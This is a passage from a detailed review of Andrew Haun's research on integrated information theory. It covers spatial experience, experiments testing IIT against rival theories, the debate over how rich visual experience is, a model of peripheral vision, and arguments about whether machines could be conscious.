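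Training made the gap look smaller, and the effect was largest when the dots were 4.4 degrees apart. At that separation, the perceived gap shrank by 3.5% on average, or about 0.15 degrees, compared with 1.1% when the dots were 1.2 degrees closer together or further apart. Song and colleagues had expected the effect to peak at an intermediate separation, because dots that are too close activate overlapping groups of neurons, and no lateral connections link the two groups if the dots are too far apart. In the primary visual cortex, 4.4 degrees corresponds to about 12 millimetres, which is within the reach of lateral connections.

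The contraction peaked at different separations for different people, so the researchers also aligned the results at each person's peak, where the contraction averaged 7.2%. Pairs of dots 0.4 and 0.8 degrees further apart than the training pair also looked closer together, by 4.2% and 3.6%, although participants had not trained at those positions. These figures are probably too high, because choosing each person's peak also selects for random error that made the contraction look larger. The 3.5% average is a safer estimate of the effect's size.

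Song and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured any change in the brain and could not rule out changes in attention or in the signals from the eye. They argued that neither would explain why the effect peaked at a middle distance. That is a good reason to suspect lateral connections, but it does not show that connections matter independently of activity, which IIT requires. Stronger connections would normally also change how neurons respond to the test dots, and a theory that attributes perceived distance to those responses could explain the contraction equally well.

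### Does the account explain how space feels?

The four relations may not be specific to space. Periods of time also overlap, contain one another and join into longer periods, so an afternoon seems to satisfy the relations as well as the sky does. In the companion paper *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) contrast feeling extended with "flowing in time", but if time also satisfies the four relations, its flow must come from something else. Haun and Tononi can at least distinguish a line from a surface, because a line can be covered by spots that overlap only two at a time, whereas a surface requires places where three overlap. They left depth, the felt centre of space and how objects and colours attach to places for later work.

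Haun and Tononi also reply to the objection that the match is too easy, since stretches of a ruler overlap, contain one another and join up just as groups of units in a row do. They argue that the order on a ruler exists for whoever looks at it, while the order in a grid consists of causes and effects within the grid. Geometry also allows any combination of parts, including C with F, but the grid has only the combinations that are irreducible. They add that position can be read from a camera sensor, which nobody thinks experiences space, and that a dreamer can see a starry sky with no sky in view.

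These replies explain why Haun and Tononi look for the structure inside the brain, but they do not show that the structure must be IIT's. The comparison with scrambled networks is also fairly weak, because a scrambled network lacks any regular order. Haun and Tononi did not work out which other orderly networks would produce extended structures. They also did not calculate Φ for their row, because they were interested in the quality of experience and not its quantity. A perfect match would explain why an experience has this structure rather than another, but not why there is any experience, since IIT takes the existence of experience as its starting point.

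A related problem is that people can check the match only roughly by introspection, because attending to the place that corresponds to CDEF would also highlight CDE, DE and the other distinctions within it. Haun and Tononi describe extending the match to every distinction as an inference to the best explanation.

Hopkins and McQueen (2021) challenge this point in *Filled/non-filled pairs*. The visual system sometimes fills in colour, contours or motion where the retina receives no corresponding input. Hopkins and McQueen gave preliminary evidence that two images can look identical but differ in how much filling-in they involve. From earlier experiments, they concluded that filling-in involves brain activity with relatively high integrated information (Φ). But according to IIT, identical experiences must have the same cause–effect structure and therefore the same Φ, so such pairs would be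 counterexamples to the theory.

A defender could question the measurements, which rely on proxies for Φ, or say that the two experiences differ in ways that people fail to notice. The second answer is consistent with what Haun and Tononi say about introspection, but their account of space relies on people's ability to report the structure of their experience. Every difference that people cannot detect makes those reports less useful as evidence for a one-to-one match.

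### Tests against rival theories

Tononi and other IIT researchers have agreed to test the theory alongside its rivals in adversarial collaborations, in which supporters of competing theories commit to their predictions in advance. One compared IIT with global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) reports recordings from 256 people that matched some predictions of each theory but challenged central claims of both. The main problem for IIT was a lack of sustained synchronization within the posterior cortex, where Haun and Tononi locate the grids. But synchronization is a feature of neural activity, and their account also gives a role to connections between silent neurons.

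INTREPID, a collaboration funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, tests that role more directly. Tononi leads it with the neuroscientists Cyriel Pennartz and Karl Friston. It compares IIT with two theories based on predictive processing, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. According to Pennartz's neurorepresentationalism, consciousness arises when the brain combines such predictions into a rich representation of the surroundings. Friston's theory, active inference, gives a central role to choosing actions that reduce uncertainty, including shifts of attention.

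Haun is the second author of the collaboration's review, *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (2025), which *Neuroscience and Biobehavioral Reviews* published in 2026. Corcoran, Haun and colleagues compare what the three theories try to explain, how they explain it and which methods they favour. They also separate predictions that follow from a theory's core from those that need auxiliary assumptions. This distinction matters because an experiment often tests one theory more directly than the others. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025) explains that supporters of the other theories may then have to add assumptions to produce any prediction, and that they have less confidence in that prediction. The review also proposes combining the results of all the experiments into one measure of support for each theory.

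Haun is also an author of *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026), which describes an INTREPID study. Each eye has a blind spot where the retina has no receptors, and the cortex devotes less tissue to that region. The team therefore takes IIT to predict that people may experience less space there. Active inference predicts less precise judgements but no distortion, and neurorepresentationalism predicts little distortion or none. In each experiment, 32 people are to judge distances, areas and curved motion near the blind spot, with nothing shown on its edges. Earlier studies found little or no distortion, which counts somewhat against IIT, though they were designed to answer a different question. When the protocol was published in January 2026, data collection was under way and the only results reported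 were simulated.

According to IIT, a silent neuron still contributes to the cause–effect structure because it could fire. The theory therefore predicts that inactivating the neuron removes this contribution, even though its activity does not change. *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test this prediction in mice. Haun is not a named author, but the prediction comes from Haun and Tononi's account.

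The mice see two small striped patches for 200 milliseconds, one on each side, and lick left or right to show where the midpoint between them lies. On some trials, the researchers shine light on the left primary visual cortex, which handles the right side of space. A light-sensitive protein then inactivates the neurons there, except for those that respond to the patch and a margin around them. In the most informative arrangement, the midpoint is on the right. A mouse that has lost the right side of space should lick left more often, towards the only patch it can still locate. The predictions depend on how active the neurons were beforehand:

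| Activity before inactivation | IIT | Neurorepresentationalism | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically indistinguishable from zero | More left licks (high confidence) | No change (high) | No change (medium) |
| Some firing, but no significant effect on other areas | More left licks (high) | No change (medium) | No change (medium) |
| Normal background firing | More left licks (high) | More left licks (medium) | Change in either direction (low) |

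The first two rows matter most because only IIT predicts a change there. In pilot recordings from two mice, a plain grey screen kept background firing close to zero, a black screen allowed a little, and static visual noise raised it enough to affect another brain area. When the protocol appeared in February 2025, data collection was at an early stage, and these recordings were the only data on the three activity levels.

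The design makes it easier for IIT to gain support than to lose it. Both rival theories predict a null result when silent neurons are inactivated, but Takahashi and colleagues say that a null result should not count for or against any theory without other, positive evidence. This is because they cannot reliably inactivate the silent parts of the smaller visual areas beyond the primary cortex, and those areas might preserve a coarser experience of space.

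## How much people see at a glance, and Haun's position on machine consciousness

Haun and Tononi's account of space treats every spot in an expanse as part of the experience, so even the experience of an empty sky has an enormous number of parts. But many psychologists and philosophers think that visual experience is sparse, consisting of a rough impression of the scene and the few objects that have the viewer's attention. They infer this because people often fail to notice or report what is in front of them. Others think that experience is rich, and that people see far more than they can report.

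Both sides cite an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly showed people 12 letters, and they could name only three or four. But when a tone just after the letters disappeared indicated which row to name, they could name most of that row. They did not know the row in advance, so they must have held information about most of the letters for a moment. The philosopher Ned Block concludes that people consciously see all the letters but cannot report them all before they fade. A defender of the sparse view can reply that the information became conscious only when the tone drew attention to it.

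Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher defended a version of the sparse view in 2016. They proposed that people see a few items in detail and, for the rest, only "ensemble statistics", summaries such as the mix of colours in a group of dots. Some of their best evidence comes from a 2013 experiment by Brady and Tenenbaum, in which people judged whether two five-by-five arrays of coloured dots were the same. People performed as if they had seen only four or five of the 25 dots when the arrays shared certain statistics, but nearly all of them when those statistics differed. According to Cohen and colleagues, experience seems rich because people can tell from the summaries how much more they could see by attending to the other items.

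### Reports and their limits

Haun, Tononi and colleagues (2017), in *Are we underestimating the richness of visual experience?*, answered Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher with an argument about colour and another about method. The outer retina has a low density of cones, the receptors for colour, and people often cannot name the colour of a small object seen out of the corner of the eye. Defenders of the sparse view had suggested that memory or expectation supplies the colours that people think they see there. Haun and colleagues replied that the object is too small, because the cortex devotes less tissue to each degree of the visual field as distance from the centre of gaze increases. If experimenters enlarge coloured patches to compensate, the patches look vivid even far from the centre. *Deflating inflation* (2019), which discusses many limits of peripheral vision, accepts this point about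 colour.

Haun and colleagues argued that experimenters usually allow only a few answers, such as the name of a letter or "same" and "different", so the data cannot contain anything else. Someone who names four of Sperling's letters also sees many black marks in rows and columns on a bright, extended background, and could say with confidence that the display contained no dog. They suggested collecting free descriptions or drawings and using software to measure how much these contain. This differs from Haun's 2013 contrast study, which relied on thousands of forced choices.

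Several philosophers and psychologists responded in a 2018 online discussion, *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya*. Ian Phillips asked what experience was supposed to be richer than. Cristian Giron, Hakwan Lau and J.D. Knotts said that "many black marks in rows and columns" sounded like a summary, and that Haun and colleagues needed to explain where a summary ends and rich experience begins. The objection is serious because Cohen and colleagues would expect people to give that kind of description.

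In reply, Haun and colleagues called the statistical account "literally inconceivable" as a description of experience. They asked what it would be like to see a few actual dots among others that were only probably red or blue. Their argument relies on introspection, and the two sides disagree about how reliable introspection is. But they did identify a gap in the sparse view, because ensemble statistics can explain how people perform in a matching task without explaining how the other 20 dots look.

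Haun and colleagues had also cited a study in which people judged their own accuracy about equally well for fleeting sensory memories and for items in working memory. Phillips pointed out that the study could measure this only for memories that a cue had selected, and both sides expect people to be conscious of those.

Failures to notice things are stronger evidence for the sparse view. People judging the size of a shape off to one side can miss a black square at the centre of their gaze, and some viewers of a well-known film fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Nico Orlandi added that people miss gradual changes in a picture even when experimenters let them report any change, so restrictive questions cannot fully explain these failures.

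Haun and colleagues conceded that no change of method would make the gorilla visible to these viewers. They argued that the viewers still see moving people, the colour of the background and the layout of the scene, which experimenters rarely ask about. *An embarrassment of richnesses* (2024) likewise argues that such failures are consistent with people experiencing everything they think they do. That is a fairly weak defence, since the failures are also consistent with sparse experience.

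Tsuchiya later tried a less restrictive kind of report. In *The 15th Asia-Pacific Conference on Vision*, Tsuchiya, Walter and colleagues (2019) reported an experiment in which people saw a photograph for 133 milliseconds and then judged whether each of more than 640 words suitably described something in it. The researchers estimated that people could express at least 35 times as much as in traditional experiments. However, someone who recognizes a beach can guess that "sand" fits without having seen any. Haun and colleagues had raised this problem in 2017, writing that the hard part would be telling a report of experience from an inference or invention. In *More than words*, Hirschhorn and Mudrik (2024) asked whether free reports can measure richness at all, and noted that the existing evidence on both sides is often indirect.

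### Colour and sharpness away from the centre of gaze

Orlandi and Giron's group also objected that enlarging the patches is artificial, because an orange does not grow when someone looks away from it. Haun and colleagues replied that natural scenes, with their 1/f spectrum, have plenty of coarse structure, so an ordinary view should contain enough colour to activate neurons that respond to large areas. Haun's *What is visible across the visual field?* (2021) tested this reasoning with a detailed model of human vision.

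Two main limits on peripheral vision went into the model. One is acuity, the finest pattern that a person can make out. It falls with the distance *E* from the centre of gaze, in degrees, roughly as

acuity at *E* = central acuity × *E*<sub>2</sub> / (*E* + *E*<sub>2</sub>)

where *E*<sub>2</sub> is the distance at which acuity has halved. From published measurements, Haun estimated *E*<sub>2</sub> as 6.22 degrees for light–dark patterns and 1.82 degrees for red–green ones. At 20 degrees, acuity is therefore down to about 24% of its central value for light–dark patterns and 8% for red–green. The other limit is contrast sensitivity, which also falls with distance, and fastest for fine patterns.

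Each point in the model's visual field has a set of filters that respond to patterns of different sizes and orientations, in light–dark, red–green and blue–yellow contrast. Local acuity sets the filters' size, so they get larger away from the centre, but their arrangement is otherwise the same everywhere. A gain-control formula like those in Haun's earlier work then converts each filter's output into d′, the strength of a signal relative to noise. In simulated experiments, the model detected patterns about as well as people do.

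Haun then gave the model 100 colourful panoramas from Wikipedia, each covering a square 32 degrees wide. To estimate the visible image, he weighted each part of the panorama by how reliably the model could detect it. Reliability here is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0.68 for a d′ of 2 and 0.95 for a d′ of 4.

To measure colour, Haun sampled patches of this image at different distances from the centre and calculated their colour saturation and variety of hues. When the patches grew with distance, as the focus of attention does, saturation hardly changed and the variety of hues rose by about 0.01 bits per degree. When the patches stayed the same size, the most saturated colours became somewhat duller with distance and the variety of hues fell by about 0.04 bits per degree, from a typical value of around 4 bits.

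Haun considers the overall effect of distance negligible because, he argues, people probably cannot attend to patches of a fixed size across the visual field. But a loss of 0.04 bits per degree adds up to one bit over 25 degrees, which is like halving the number of equally common hues. The conclusion about colour therefore depends a good deal on how attention samples a scene.

Haun distinguished the physical detail in an edge from how sharp the edge looks. An edge should look sharp if all the filters at that place respond to it, and blurred if the coarse filters respond but the finest do not. A slightly blurred edge can fail to drive the finest filters at the centre of gaze. In the periphery even the finest filters are fairly coarse, so the same edge drives them all and should look sharp. Haun quotes the vision scientist Stuart Anstis, who observed that the world does not look blurred to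 people just because they cannot see bacteria with the naked eye. In the panoramas, the share of places where all the filters responded strongly rose towards the periphery.

Measurements from human observers support this only in part. In 1997, Galvin and colleagues asked people to match the blur of an edge in the periphery to that of an edge at the centre of gaze. People chose a central edge that was physically sharper, so the peripheral edge looked less blurred than it was. Haun's model predicts this effect but exaggerates it, with an error that reaches about 2 minutes of arc at 32 degrees and beyond. Haun suggests several explanations, including crowding (interference between neighbouring shapes in peripheral vision) and a fault in the model of blur.

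The model is based on measurements from people who were attending to the patterns. To simulate inattention, Haun cut the maximum response of every filter by a quarter. The saturation of the most vivid colours fell only from 0.54 to 0.51, though the density of sharp edges fell more, from 0.27 to 0.21. Strong signals remain reliable even when weakened. Halving a d′ of 8 still leaves a reliability of 0.95, whereas halving a d′ of 2 reduces reliability from 0.68 to 0.38. Haun therefore suggests that people who miss an unattended object may still see its colours and textures but fail to recognize what they belong to.

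The model undermines the inference that the periphery looks dull and blurry because acuity there is poor. Its uniformity is partly assumed, since the filters differ only in scale, but the good match with human thresholds makes that assumption reasonable. Haun cautions that the results concern what is visible, and that the brain might not use all the available information in experience.

Cohen, Botch and Robertson reported some of the best evidence for this possibility in 2020. People explored real-world scenes in a virtual-reality headset that tracked their gaze, while the researchers removed the colour everywhere except around the point they were looking at. In the most extreme condition, less than 5% of the display was in colour, and almost a third of the participants did not notice. If Haun's model is right, colour should be clearly visible in the periphery, so poor peripheral colour vision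 cannot explain why they missed the change.

Haun discusses a similar earlier result, in which people judged briefly shown scenes to be fully coloured although a large part of each was grey. Haun argues that if the grey part really looked coloured, people were wrong about the picture but right about their own experience. Giron and colleagues doubted that the brain could fill in so much colour at once. The viewers might instead have assumed that the scene was in colour, which would have led to the same answers.

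### Why richness matters to IIT

The dispute matters for IIT because even the short row of units in Haun and Tononi's spatial model had a cause–effect structure with a great many parts. Such a large structure would be a poor match for a glance that contained only four or five objects and a summary.

Haun and Tononi (2025) argued for the rich view in *The unfathomable richness of seeing*, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, where Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher's paper had also appeared. They had posted a preprint with the same title in 2024, and their laboratory's publication list puts both versions under IIT. No one seems to have published a reply yet. The main difficulty for a view like theirs is that the four relations of felt space generate far more regions than anyone could report one by one, so much of the proposed richness cannot be tested directly.

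Haun had defended the link between IIT and perception in a single-author commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2022. He was answering a critique, *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (Merker, Williford and Rudrauf, 2022), which examined whether Φ really measures consciousness. According to the summary in *Functional theories can describe many features of conscious phenomenology* (Velmans, 2022), Merker and his colleagues argued that integrated information is neither identical to consciousness nor sufficient for it. They also thought that projective geometry, the mathematics of perspective, better captures the spatial side of experience.

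Haun called the critique misguided in several ways but focused on its claim that IIT lacks a connection to careful phenomenology. Haun argued that IIT is well placed to explain perceptual phenomena, and linked the theory to psychophysics. Experiments like the one in which training made two dots look closer together support this claim. However, Merker and colleagues have a valid point about perspective, since Haun and Tononi had not yet explained the felt centre of space. Tononi and others at the laboratory, but not Haun, published a separate reply, *IIT, half masked and half disfigured* (2022).

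### Conscious machines

Haun is not known to have said publicly whether he personally thinks machines could be conscious. The closest source is the IIT 4.0 paper, which he wrote with Tononi and many others. It compares small networks that perform the same function but have different cause–effect structures. According to the theory, these networks cannot have the same experience. The same reasoning applies to computers. A program could reproduce everything a person says and does, but whether the computer running it had any experience would depend on the causes and effects among its physical parts.

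This does not rule out conscious machines. Under IIT, a system need not be alive or made of carbon to be conscious, so an artificial device with the right physical organization would be conscious whether or not it was intelligent. Haun also co-wrote two other papers that fit this position, the comparison of maps and grids by Grasso and colleagues and the reply to the unfolding argument. Co-writing theoretical papers shows what Haun thinks the theory implies, but not how confident Haun is that it is true.

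Some of Haun's colleagues, including Graham Findlay and Tononi, went further in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), which Haun did not co-author. They designed a very simple computer out of on–off units and had it simulate another small system exactly. By IIT's analysis, the computer did not reproduce that system's cause–effect structure, regardless of what the system did. They concluded that a digital computer might simulate human behaviour, possibly even by simulating each neuron in a brain, without having human experience. This conclusion, like the one about the twins in the unfolding argument, holds only for someone who accepts IIT.

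Tononi made a broader case with Block and the neuroscientist Anil Seth in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, published in *Nature* in October (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026). They argue that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. They also challenge the idea that the right computation is enough, and draw on theories in which consciousness depends on what a system is made of or how it is physically built. They conclude that silicon-based AI is unlikely to become conscious, however intelligent it gets, and that researchers should assume by default that "AI is not conscious and should not be treated as such".

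That default would be a change for many people in the field. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, cited in the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's book draft *AI and Consciousness*, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. The article is not simply a statement of IIT. Schwitzgebel associates both Seth and Block with a biological view of consciousness, and a biological requirement would exclude some machines that IIT could count as conscious.

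The neuroscientist Steve Fleming replied on December 1. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that Seth and colleagues define intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that it covers any ability a psychologist could measure. A machine's abilities would then count only as more intelligence, however closely they resembled those that accompany consciousness in people. Fleming thinks this definition decides the question in advance. Research on human consciousness has progressed by comparing conscious with unconscious processing, and it has linked consciousness to functions such as metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Fleming thinks experiments should determine whether those functions need biology.

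The objection is strong against the distinction between intelligence and consciousness alone, but weaker against IIT, which allows evidence about machines from their physical causes and effects, though not from their abilities. Fleming's remaining disagreement with the article is about ethics. Seth and colleagues worry that treating AI as conscious would divert concern from people and animals. Fleming replies that moral status might rest instead on features of living things, such as frailty and the need to keep themselves alive, so people could one day accept a machine as having a mind like theirs without owing it the same concern.
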